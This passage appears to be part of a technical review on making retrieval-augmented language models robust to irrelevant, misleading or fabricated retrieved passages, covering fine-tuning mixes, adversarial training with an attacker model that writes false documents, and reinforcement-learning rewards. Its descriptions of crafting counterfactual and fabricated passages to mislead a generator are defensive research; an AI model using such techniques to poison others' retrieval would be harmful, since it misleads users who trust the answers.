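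The researchers tested on five datasets. Natural Questions items need one lookup each, while 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle questions need several, such as where Isabella of Bourbon's father died. For StrategyQA and Fermi questions, the model must also work out which steps are needed, as when asked whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. For every dataset except Natural Questions, the model writes intermediate questions, and the system retrieves a passage for each one. Training on such questions requires correct intermediate steps, which GPT-3 wrote. For StrategyQA, the researchers kept GPT-3's steps only if five attempts all led to the same correct answer.

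The table gives average scores on the three datasets that were large enough for training.

| Passages in training | Tested with top result | Tested with low-ranked result | Tested with random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Top result | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Equal mix of all three | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

The model trained and tested without passages averaged 48.7. The model with mixed training scored 48.4 when given random passages, so the passages did almost no harm. It also made slightly better use of top results than the other two models. Together, these results meet both conditions for robustness that Yoran and colleagues set.

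However, mixing helped much more with random passages than with near-misses. With low-ranked results, training on the mix scored only 0.4 points higher than training on top results alone. Top results already include some false positives, so a model trained on them also learns that copying can fail. The study is therefore good evidence for training with real, imperfect retrieval, but weaker evidence that the mix protects against near-misses.

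With retrieval, a smaller model given this training outperformed a larger model without it. When given top search results, the 13-billion-parameter model with mixed training answered 45.7% of the Natural Questions items correctly, while Llama-2-70B without fine-tuning scored at most 42.4% with any of the prompts tested. Without retrieval, Llama-2-70B scored 38.4%, compared with 34.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned without passages.

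### The entailment back-off

For models they could not train, Yoran and colleagues tried checking the output. The system answers twice, once with the passage and once without it. An entailment model with 407 million parameters then estimates the probability that the passage supports the first answer. If that probability is below 0.5, the system uses the second answer. For the Jason question, the Gerhardt sentence doesn't support either actor in the role, so the system should fall back on its second answer, Steve Burton.

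The next table shows the results for Llama-2-13B without fine-tuning. Its prompt included solved examples with both top and low-ranked results.

| Dataset | No retrieval | Top result | Top result, checked | Random passage | Random passage, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
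| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

The check removed nearly all the harm, but on 2WikiMQA it also cut the gain over no retrieval from 21.1 points to 7.0.

On that dataset, the entailment model put the probability of support below one third for 83% of the questions with top results. Yet retrieval raised accuracy on those questions by 12 percentage points. The researchers examined 25 cases per dataset in which retrieval had helped despite a low probability. In about half, the passage did support the answer and the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the output was correct although the passage did not directly support it, partly because a language model can combine a passage with information from its training.

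The problem is worse for questions with several steps because every step has to pass the check. If the check wrongly rejects one in five good steps, a correct three-step chain passes only about half the time. A trained generator avoids this loss because it can use part of a passage without accepting or rejecting the whole.

### Training on the hardest of four versions

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, select training passages according to the model's current errors. They give each question in four versions. One has only a gold passage, and the others add an irrelevant passage, a related passage without the answer, or a counterfactual passage. Their method, RAAT, calculates the loss on all four and combines the largest and smallest:

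L = 2 [L_max + 0.1 (L_max − L_min)²] + L_cls

The squared term penalises uneven performance, so that the model does not become good at only one kind of passage. L_cls is the loss of an added classifier that predicts the version from the model's internal state. Suppose the four losses are 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, with the counterfactual version the hardest, and L_cls is 0.5. The term in brackets is 1.3 + 0.1 × 1.0² = 1.4, and the total is 3.3. In training, related and counterfactual passages produced the largest loss in about two thirds of the 9,000 updates.

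The test has 3,000 questions, and every prompt contains a gold passage. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Gold passage alone | With related passage | With counterfactual passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| Gold passages only | 74.0 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mix | 73.8 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| All four versions of each question | 80.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
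| RAAT | 83.1 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

Adding a counterfactual passage lowered the score of the model trained only on gold passages (second row) by 8.6 points, compared with 5.4 for the mix and about 1 for each of the last two methods. Compared with simply training on all four versions, RAAT's loss raised accuracy by about 3 points in every condition but did not make a counterfactual passage less harmful. Most of the improvement came from the extra versions. They also gave the model four times as many training examples, which may explain why it did better even with a gold passage alone.

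A loss of one point is surprisingly small for a task that requires choosing between contradictory passages. Fang and colleagues made the false passages for both training and testing by replacing the answer in a gold passage, and such edits can leave traces, as with the altered documents that Kim used. In an example from Fang and colleagues, the false passage lists *Titanic*'s earnings as $659.4 million in North America and $2.528 billion elsewhere, for a total of $5.187 billion, but the two parts add up to only $3.187 billion. A model could learn to detect inconsistencies like this without having learned how much the film earned.

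### Labelling the documents

RAAT uses its classifier only during training. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Why So Gullible?*, use the output of a similar component when the system answers. They train this component, a discriminator, to identify documents that contain false information, using sets in which some documents have been altered. They also tried telling GPT-3.5 to find and ignore the altered documents before answering.

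The two approaches can work together. The discriminator is part of a smaller question-answering model called FiD, and the system can insert its verdicts into GPT-3.5's prompt. *Why So Gullible?* describes their strengths as complementary because the discriminator is precise on this task and GPT-3.5 has more general knowledge. Hong and colleagues found that both the discriminator and the prompting made models significantly more robust to conflicting documents. The combined method also suits a commercial model whose weights the user cannot train, but it depends on the verdicts being right and the larger model following them.

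*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the generator itself on two tasks. In one, the model reads five documents and labels each as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant, or incorrect. In the other, it answers the question from a list that contains defective documents. Both tasks use the ordinary fine-tuning loss. When in use, the model writes only the answer, so answering takes about as long as it did before this training.

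To simulate the three kinds of defect, Tu and colleagues took unhelpful documents from below rank 50 in the search results and irrelevant documents from anywhere in the collection. They created incorrect documents by using a small Llama model to generate a wrong answer and rewrite the retrieved documents to support it.

They drew 20,000 questions from three datasets for training and validation and tested on 3,000 others. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, the model scored 26.5% without documents.

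| Training | Original results | Five unhelpful | Five irrelevant | Five incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 16.9 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Labelling, and answering from original results | 49.7 | 28.4 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| Answering from defective lists | 42.7 | 28.9 | 25.4 | 30.3 |
| Both RbFT tasks | 48.4 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 33.8 |

Before RbFT, five irrelevant documents cut the model's accuracy from 26.5% to 7.1%. After RbFT, the model answered 28.2% of questions correctly with such documents, so they had largely stopped distracting it. Labelling was most useful when some of the documents were good, while practice with defective lists mattered more when all of them were incorrect.

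Surprisingly, the trained model did better with five incorrect documents than with five irrelevant ones. The incorrect documents are rewrites of relevant ones, so they can still contain useful clues. For example, one question asks for the home city of the group that took over the Canadian firm Roden Brothers in 1953, which is Montreal. The untrained model answered Toronto, which the documents mention. But the documents also name the buyer, Henry Birks and Sons, so a model that knows where Birks is based can work out the correct answer. The rewriting model may also have missed some mentions of correct answers. The trained model's 33.8% is therefore probably higher than it would score on false documents written from scratch.

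### An attacker that writes the false documents

In *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), the false documents become harder as training proceeds. An attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, reads a question and a retrieved document and writes a similar but misleading document. For a question about the language of Jamaica, it wrote that "Jamaican German" is among the most widely spoken languages there.

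The system then measures how unlikely the generator finds the correct answer after reading each fabrication. The most and least damaging fabrications become a pair of preferred and rejected outputs. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses such pairs, makes the attacker more likely to write text like the preferred one. The generator, a Llama-2-7B model, next trains on lists that contain the new fabrications in shuffled order. Its loss is

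L = −log p(answer | attacked list) + α · KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the generator's probabilities differ between the original list and the attacked one. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. Suppose the answer is one of two possible words. If the right word has a probability of 0.9 with the original list and 0.5 with the attacked one, the first term is 0.69 and the divergence is 0.37. With α = 0.2, the value Zhu and colleagues chose, the loss is about 0.77.

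They tested the generator with five retrieved documents and five fabrications by Mixtral-8×7B, which was not the attacker. Exact match on Natural Questions rose from 46.3% after ordinary fine-tuning to 54.2% after two rounds against the attacker. The gains on TriviaQA and WebQuestions were smaller, at 2.0 and 2.4 points. A third round did not help on average. With α = 0, the model reached only 46.9% on Natural Questions after two rounds, so most of the gain there depended on the divergence term.

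### Long prompts full of hard negatives

The methods so far use ten documents at most. Newer models can read hundreds, so a system could retrieve more and leave the selection to the generator. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on Natural Questions first rose with the number of passages and then usually levelled off or fell.

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that a gold passage is included, but it also adds hard negatives. For example, suppose that 70% of questions have a gold passage among the first 5 results and 90% among the first 40. If the generator correctly answers 75% of the questions that have a gold passage when given 5 results, but only 55% when given 40, overall accuracy falls from 52.5% to 49.5%, counting questions without a retrieved gold passage as wrong.

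Accuracy peaked earlier and then fell faster with the dense retriever e5 than with the keyword method BM25, even though e5 found a relevant passage among its top 40 for 90% of the questions, compared with 73% for BM25. To find out why, Jin and colleagues kept one gold passage fixed and added hard negatives from different retrievers. Those from e5 lowered accuracy more than those from BM25, and random passages did the least harm. Hard negatives lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy, but random passages had little effect on it. Amiraz and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the distracting effect of single passages.

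Jin and colleagues put the highest-ranked passages at the two ends of the list, in the order 1, 3, 5, ..., 6, 4, 2, because models tended to neglect the middle. Reordering made little difference with few passages but improved accuracy with many. It may help less with current models, since position mattered little for GPT-5.2 in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

Fine-tuning on long lists of retrieved passages gave larger improvements. Jin and colleagues trained Gemma 2, Mistral NeMo and Gemini 1.0 Pro on questions with retrieved passages, using the correct answer as the target. The training data covered factual questions, conversations, fact-checking and examination questions. On datasets not used in training, the fine-tuned models did better than the ordinary chat versions given the same passages, and their accuracy generally fell less as the list grew. Training with 40 passages, the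 most that fit into Gemma's prompt, worked best even when the test used fewer.

A second version of the training added a paragraph before each answer, explaining which passages are relevant. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote these paragraphs for the training data. Models trained this way did better still, though some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning in general. Writing a paragraph for every question also makes answers slower and more expensive.

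### Whether stronger models still need robust training

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Robust RAG* that elaborate training methods matter less as models improve. On TriviaQA, they compared four ways of choosing the training passage. The best scored 14.65% higher than the worst for Llama-2-7B, but only 4.36% higher for Llama-3-8B. Training Llama-3-8B on a randomly chosen retrieved passage gave 60.6% exact matches, compared with 60.8% for the top result.

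They offer several explanations. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 was slightly more confident in its wrong answers on HotpotQA than in its right ones, while Llama-3 was more confident in its right ones. In the case they examined, simple and elaborate training produced similar attention patterns, with a clear focus on the document containing the answer. If a newer model's confidence already reflects how reliable its answers are, a special loss may add little.

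The two percentages are relative and correspond to 7.4 and 2.5 points. They exclude four of the eight training methods that Ding and colleagues tested. With all eight included, the gap on TriviaQA shrinks only from 14.65% to 11.74% (the paper reports 13.55% for the first figure, but the figure calculated from its scores is 14.65%). The next table gives average exact match on four datasets. IRM is a loss that penalises differences in performance between retrieval conditions.

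| Training passage or loss | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only, dropping questions without one | 35.62 | 41.36 |
| Gold if available, otherwise top result | 39.34 | 46.01 |
| Top result | 41.66 | 49.15 |
| Random choice from the question's own results | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Passage retrieved for another question | 39.82 | 45.87 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mix | 40.74 | 47.82 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 |
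| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 |

The table supports Ding and colleagues' claim about the special losses. IRM was 5 points better than training on top results for Llama-2 but 2 points worse for Llama-3. For Llama-3, RAAT also did worse than training on any choice of passages except gold passages alone.

The results suggest that the choice of training passages matters. Llama-3 scored 41.36 when trained only on gold passages, almost 8 points lower than when trained on top results. The smaller training set may explain some of this difference, because the gold-only version dropped every question without a gold passage among the top 20. The model in the second row was trained with those questions included and still scored 3.1 points lower than the one trained on top results. It also saw some imperfect passages, so this comparison may understate the harm of training only on gold passages. The "random" passages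 come from the question's own search results and are often relevant. The model trained on truly unrelated passages, in the fifth row, scored 3.3 points lower than the one trained on top results.

For larger models, Ding and colleagues compared only four ways of choosing passages, and the differences were small. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored between 38.9% and 40.0%. Llama-3-70B scored 46.1% after training on top results and 43.7% after training on random ones, so random passages did not always work as well as top results.

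All of these tests use ordinary retrieval, without planted falsehoods. Fang and colleagues found much larger differences between training methods when a false passage was present, but they trained only Llama-2-7B. The evidence against elaborate losses is therefore strongest for ordinary search errors, and settling the question for false passages would require a comparison on stronger models. For most systems, training on whatever the retriever returns is the practical choice, because it is the easiest method and one of the best in this table.

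### Transfer to new questions, retrievers and errors

Robust training is of limited use if it works only on the errors in the training data. The evidence that it carries over to new question sets is fairly good. Yoran and colleagues trained models on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA and tested them on Bamboogle with random passages. Models with mixed training scored 43.6, compared with 29.8 for models trained without passages. On Fermi, mixed training was no better than training on top results. Fine-tuning also lowered the score on Bamboogle without retrieval, from 47.4 for the original model to 40.8 for a model fine-tuned without passages.

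Gold-only training transferred badly to other datasets. After Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B this way on HotpotQA, it scored 30.3% on Natural Questions and 58.7% on TriviaQA, almost the same as without training. Training on the top retrieval results for HotpotQA instead gave scores of 34.3% and 62.2%, respectively.

How well a fine-tuned generator works with a different retriever depends on how similar that retriever is to the one used in training. Jin and colleagues found that training with BM25's passages carried over better to Contriever, and training with e5's passages carried over better to BGE, another dense retriever. Training with a mixture of passages from BM25 and e5 worked best with all four retrievers. A team that replaces its retriever may therefore need to fine-tune the generator again, even if the new retriever is better.

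Protection against new kinds of error is harder to assess. The training mix used by Yoran and colleagues contains no deliberately false passages, yet in the test by Fang and colleagues, such passages did less damage after training on this mix than after gold-only training. Training on ordinary retrieval errors therefore gives some protection against falsehoods. In ATM, three rounds of training raised exact match on Natural Questions by 7.5 points when Mixtral-8×7B wrote the fabrications, but by only 5.0 points when Llama-3-70B wrote them. The attacker and Mixtral both come from Mistral, so the generator may have learned some features of their style. Against the Llama fabrications, Yoran and colleagues' older 13-billion-parameter model scored 49.1%, compared with 46.3% for ATM's 7-billion-parameter model.

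### Learning to ignore the passages

Training on bad retrievals can also teach a model to disregard good ones. In the RbFT results, the model trained only on defective lists scored 42.7% with the original search results, slightly below the untrained model's 43.8%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but 18,000 training examples should have improved the model's answers. A model whose training included the labelling task and the original results scored 49.7%. Training on the most distracting passages had a similar negative effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

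This can happen with ATM's loss. In the example with two possible words, the generator gave the right one a probability of 0.9 with the original list and 0.5 with the attacked one, for a loss of 0.77. If its probability with the original list also fell to 0.5, the divergence would be zero and the loss would drop to 0.69, even though the generator had become worse at using good documents. In practice, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced exact match on Natural Questions after two rounds from 54.2% to 44.4%, below the starting point of 46.3%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training, but a generator that increasingly ignored its documents would produce the same result.

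A simple precaution is to keep enough unaltered retrieval results in the training data and to include them in the loss. It also helps to report accuracy separately for questions that the model cannot answer alone but whose answers appear in a gold passage, because the overall average can stay the same while the model gets better at resisting bad passages and worse at using good ones.

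## Reinforcement learning that rewards separating good evidence from bad

Supervised training needs a target text for every prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, can depend on anything the scorer can check, including which passages the model used.

Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

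A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose the prompt contains the question about Jason and both the Gerhardt and Burton passages. Two of four responses name Steve Burton and get a reward of 1, and two name Jason Gerhardt and get 0. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the Burton responses have an advantage of +1 and the Gerhardt responses have an advantage of −1. If all four responses had the same reward, the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

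### What a reward for the answer leaves out

Every token of a response, including the reasoning before the answer, gets the same advantage. If one correct response compares the two passages and the other ignores them and names Burton from memory, both get +1. Training can therefore improve answers without improving the use of evidence.

The problem is worse when a question needs several passages. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, train a model to list the chunks of a long document that it will use before it answers. They prove that, with a reward for the answer alone, the training signal for selecting a needed chunk is

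p(1 − p) × (average reward with the chunk − average reward without it)

where p is the probability that the model selects it. Suppose a question needs three chunks, the model selects each with probability 0.1, and only a response with all three gets the reward. Selecting one chunk helps only when the other two are also there, which happens 1% of the time. The signal is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0009. An extra reward of 1 for each needed chunk adds 0.09, a hundred times as much.

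The question about Jason needs only one passage, so its signal does not vanish in this way. But if the model can already answer from memory 60% of the time, the passage can raise the average reward by at most 0.4, so the signal shrinks.

Rewarding a model for finding the chunks it needs would also teach it to list every chunk, so Chen and colleagues use a score that falls when the list includes irrelevant ones. The model receives nine tenths of that score only if its answer is correct. As an example of the gain over rewarding answers alone, they report that a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters scored 88.9% on RULER-QA, a test with long documents, up from 73.2%.

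### NoisyBench and a reward for finding the helpful source

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to prompts full of distracting text. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on 11 datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment (including a test of social bias) and tool use. It presents 2,766 questions without distractors, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with hard negatives. The three retrieval datasets already include hard negatives. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated long texts that seem related to the question but do not help answer it.

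The damage varied widely. On the retrieval dataset MultihopRAG, hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 but cut the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, only from 77.0 to 72.4. On most of the datasets, a question counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so a user who gets one answer may see worse results.

Lee and colleagues average scores with the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so one score near zero can largely determine the result. For the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they report a fall from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives, or 80.6%. Its score on a retail tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the reciprocal of that lower score makes up 72% of the sum. The arithmetic mean falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported fall is 38.3%, compared with 29% using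 the arithmetic mean.

To train models against distractors, they built a dataset in which some prompts contain a distractor, some a helpful hint, and some both. A hint is an encyclopedia-style text that gives useful background but not the answer. Their Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE, unrelated to the benchmark of that name by Zeng and colleagues) gives credit when the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked part of its response. A judge model checks this part against the hint. The model also gets the usual reward for a correct answer.

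The next table shows results with hard negatives. The first number is the harmonic mean over all 11 datasets. The second is the arithmetic mean over the three retrieval datasets, calculated from the individual scores.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 / 26.5 | 6.3 / 18.4 | 41.6 / 48.3 |
| Supervised | 16.7 / 18.4 | 14.7 / 16.5 | 27.5 / 30.4 |
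| Reward for the answer | 31.5 / 27.4 | 23.4 / 36.1 | 42.3 / 51.4 |
| Rewards for answer and source | 33.4 / 29.7 | 25.6 / 32.7 | 44.4 / 53.2 |

Supervised training made both Qwen models worse. It raised the DeepSeek model's overall average, but not its average on the retrieval datasets. Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases earlier abilities.

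Adding the reward for the source raised every model's overall average by about 2 points. On the retrieval datasets, it raised the two Qwen models' scores by about 2 points but lowered the DeepSeek model's by 3.4, so the evidence that it helps with retrieval errors in particular is mixed. Some of the overall gain may have little to do with distractors. With the reward for the answer alone, Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics rose from 14.4 to 27.2, and models trained with both rewards also improved on prompts without distractors.

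Two other figures are doubtful. With random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B after training with both rewards, 55% above the untrained model's 35.7, but the individual scores average 44.7, a 25% improvement. With hard negatives, the untrained model's score of 24.6 may come from a weaker version of Qwen3-4B than the one trained. The appendix names Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 as the trained model, but the benchmark results give that model 32.7 before any training, almost as high as the 33.4 reported after training.

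### Longer reasoning amid distractors

Lee and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy when hard negatives were present. They generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and saw this pattern on every benchmark and model they tested this way. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two of the four benchmarks they describe. Harder questions do not explain the pattern, because the comparison is between answers to the same question. But the length need not cause the error, since a response that goes wrong early may become long as a result.

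*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) offers stronger evidence because it also controlled how much the models reasoned. Its tasks include simple questions with irrelevant details added, such as a sentence giving the probability that a cat and a dog have certain weights. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, so the effect is not universal, and newer models may behave differently.

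*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models arithmetic problems buried in irrelevant descriptions and measured how much of their reasoning repeated the prompt word for word. All seven copied more as the prompts grew longer. At 64,000 tokens, 70.8% of the three-token sequences in Qwen-3.5-Plus's reasoning came from the prompt, compared with 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5.

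When less than 40% of the ten-token sequences in DeepSeek-V3.2's responses came from the prompt, the model solved 55% to 64% of the problems and used about 21,000 tokens. With more copying, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew to over 58,000 tokens. The pattern remained among problems with the same number of steps. Correct responses copied more of the relevant text and less of the rest, so the harm seems to come from indiscriminate copying.

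Their reward, GEAR, acts on this difference:

R = correctness + α · (overlap with the evidence) − β · (overlap with other text)

If α and β are both 0.5, for example, a correct response that overlaps 40% with the evidence and 10% with other text gets a reward of 1.15. If the overlap with other text were 60%, the reward would be 0.90. On five benchmarks, GEAR raised average scores by up to 4.6 points over rewarding correctness alone, and it shortened the reasoning. This supports the view that copying distractors causes some of the errors, although the reward also encouraged models to use the evidence more.

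### Comparing answers with and without the context

These rewards need someone to mark the helpful text. *Learning to Trust* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes DyKnow-RAG, which avoids this by comparing a model's answers with and without the retrieved text. The model rates how well a product fits a search query on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, using a four-grade scale. The retrieved text includes reviews and product descriptions, which can be promotional or misleading.

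For each query and product, the model writes one group of ratings with the retrieved text and one without. Besides training on each group, the method takes the ratings written without the text and makes them more or less likely when the text is present. It multiplies the advantage of each wrong rating by

β = 4σ(4 × (accuracy with the text − accuracy without it))

and the advantage of each right one by 0.1/β. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the text lowers accuracy from 75% to 25%, the weights are 0.21 for right ratings and 0.48 for wrong ones. If it raises accuracy from 25% to 75%, they are 0.03 and 3.5. So when the text is harmful, the model gets about seven times as much encouragement to keep a right rating despite the text. When the text is useful, training strongly discourages the model from repeating the wrong ratings it would have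 given alone.

Xu and colleagues compared these weights with fixed weights and with weights that used human judgments of whether the text was useful. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the four grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

| Gate | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 59.31 | 71.75 |
| Human labels | 60.15 | 73.05 |
| DyKnow-RAG after supervised training | 60.33 | 73.26 |
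| DyKnow-RAG after preference training | 60.45 | 75.19 |
| The same model, tested without retrieved text | 59.71 | 74.80 |

The paper's comparison uses the fourth row, where the model first had an extra round of direct preference optimisation. That round alone brought accuracy to 74.91%. If the fixed and human-labelled gates started without it, the third row is the fair comparison, and the method beats human labels by only about 0.2 points. Matching human judgments without collecting them is still useful.

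The last row shows that the model does not depend on the retrieved text, but also gains only 0.4 points of accuracy from it. With ordinary supervised training, adding the text slightly lowered macro F1, from 56.1 to 55.7 when recalculated from the four grades (the paper reports 58.1 and 57.1).

### Declaring whether the evidence suffices

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first rewards a model for judging its evidence, then scores its answer. (Pham Van and Tran's benchmark of the same name is unrelated.) The model must either quote the sentences that support its answer or declare the evidence insufficient, in which case it can still answer from memory, with a warning.

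| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
| Valid format, wrong judgment of the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5, plus credit for the quotation and the answer |

If the prompt contains only the Gerhardt sentence, a response that quotes it and names Gerhardt gets 0.5. A response that calls the evidence insufficient and then suggests Steve Burton gets 1.5. A response that suggests the wrong actor after the same warning also gets 1.5, because answers from memory don't affect the reward.

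To build the training data, Zhao and colleagues retrieved passages with several methods. They made sure that half of the examples contained the gold passages, and replaced the gold passages with distractors in the other half. A model that always answers or always declines would therefore be wrong half the time.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, in percentages. A language model judged the answers. QASPER contains questions about research papers.

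| Training | QASPER: right answers | QASPER: right refusals | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: right refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 42.2 | 89.5 | 60.8 |
| Supervised | 62.3 | 67.3 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| ARENA | 73.5 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 38.7 |
| TrustAlign | 36.8 | 61.0 | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| GRACE | 74.3 | 74.9 | 91.6 | 66.2 |

ARENA, an earlier reinforcement learning method, has a reward that does not cover missing evidence, and its model learned to answer almost regardless of whether the evidence was sufficient. TrustAlign, which trains on preferred and rejected responses, produced a model that declined to answer too often. GRACE best balanced answering and declining, although on QASPER it lost 4.5 points on questions with sufficient evidence. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, it scored 70.8% overall, slightly below the 72.4% for supervised training. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment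 only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

In another test, partly correct quotations earned no credit; only exact matches did. The model answered about as well as before, getting 92.6% right on HotpotQA, but the overlap between its quotations and the gold sentences fell from 70% to 22%. This is direct evidence that a model can answer correctly without identifying the right supporting text.

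### Rewarding the difference that evidence makes

A quotation does not prove that the quoted passage influenced the answer. CTRL-RAG, which Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *CTRL-RAG*, tests this influence directly. It calculates how probable the model finds its own response with all documents in the prompt, then removes each supporting document in turn and calculates the probability again. The reward uses the largest drop:

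E = log p(response | all documents) − lowest log p(response | all but one supporting document)

If E is above a threshold, the reward is E divided by the square root of the response's length. Otherwise it is zero.

Suppose the response "Steve Burton" is four tokens long and has a log-probability of −0.1 with all documents. If removing the Burton passage lowers it to −2.5, E is 2.4 and the reward is 1.2. If the model can already produce the answer without the passage and the log-probability falls only to −0.2, E is 0.1, which may be below the threshold.

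The gap can grow because the response becomes more probable with the evidence or less probable without it. In training, the probability with the evidence levelled off after an early rise, while the probability without it kept falling. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to rely on documents instead of memory. The model's accuracy without any documents stayed about the same, so it did not seem to forget what it knew.

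A response can also depend strongly on a document that is wrong. To avoid rewarding such "faithfully wrong" answers, a second version rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 within each group of responses and multiplies it by correctness. As a side effect, the correct response with the smallest gap can get zero, the same as a wrong one.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.6% on seven datasets after supervised training. Further training raised this to 83.6% with a reward for correctness, 83.8% with the likelihood reward, and 85.0% with both. The paper states that the likelihood reward adds over 3 points in every comparison on PRGB, a test of whether models follow documents when their own knowledge cannot help. But in the paper's results, the gains over the correctness reward are 1.4, 0, 3.6 and 2.0 points.

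### Rewards from attention heads

In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) base part of the reward on the model's internal activity. They measure the lengths of selected attention heads' output vectors while the model reads its answer, and a small classifier turns these lengths into a risk score between 0 and 1. The reward is the answer's word overlap with the reference minus a multiple of this risk score. Three differently fine-tuned copies of the model share the reward. One clarifies the question, one selects passages and one writes the answer.

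The classifier learned from pairs of true and false answers in TruthfulQA. Given a new true answer and a new false one, it ranks the false one as riskier about 76% of the time, so its scores are noisy. On RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting unsupported claims, 21.2% of the Qwen3-8B system's answers contained such claims, compared with 32.0% for the best earlier multi-agent system. Removing the classifier from the reward lowered average accuracy across three datasets by 3.3 points.

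However, the classifier never learned to compare an answer with a passage. Its training pairs differ in whether the answer is true, so it may rate a true answer from memory as safe even when no passage supports it. This could help when a retrieved passage is false, but Jia and colleagues did not test that.

*GRIT* (2026) bases part of the reward on attention weights in a model that answers questions about images containing text. Correct responses get more reward when certain heads attend strongly to the image and concentrate on a small part of it. Applying this to retrieved text would require an extra label, because a head can concentrate just as strongly on the Gerhardt sentence as on the Burton passage. Lee and colleagues measured attention in a Qwen model and found that wrong answers were associated with more attention to distractors.

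### Obedience to wrong context

A reward for using the context can also make a model repeat whatever the context contains. Pham Van and Tran mention two AI answers that faithfully repeated a forum joke and a satirical article. They argue that always trusting the context and always trusting memory are both dominated, meaning that a better rule exists whatever the mix of questions.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.3 whenever its answer follows the retrieved passage. On a question it can answer correctly from memory 20% of the time, copying a wrong passage gives 0.3, while answering from memory gives 0.2 on average. The bonus therefore teaches the model to copy wrong passages on the questions where it knows least.

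Giving the bonus only for relevant passages fixes this, but the training data must also contain enough bad passages. Suppose the model can answer 60% of questions from memory and the passage is right for 90% of them. Copying every passage gives an average reward of 0.90. Copying only the right ones and answering the rest from memory gives 0.96, so judging relevance adds only 0.06. If only half of the passages are right, the averages are 0.50 and 0.80, and judging relevance adds 0.30. The even split in GRACE's training data therefore matters as much as its reward, just as mixed passages did in supervised training.

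The methods differ in how they judge relevance and in the labels this takes.

| Method | What limits copying from bad context | Labels for each training question |
|---|---|---|
| LongRLVR | Lower reward for listing irrelevant chunks | Answer and needed chunks |
| Rationale-Aware Reward | Credit only for information in the hint | Answer and hint |
| GEAR | Penalty for copying other text | Answer and evidence spans |
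| DyKnow-RAG | Comparison with answers given without context | Answer |
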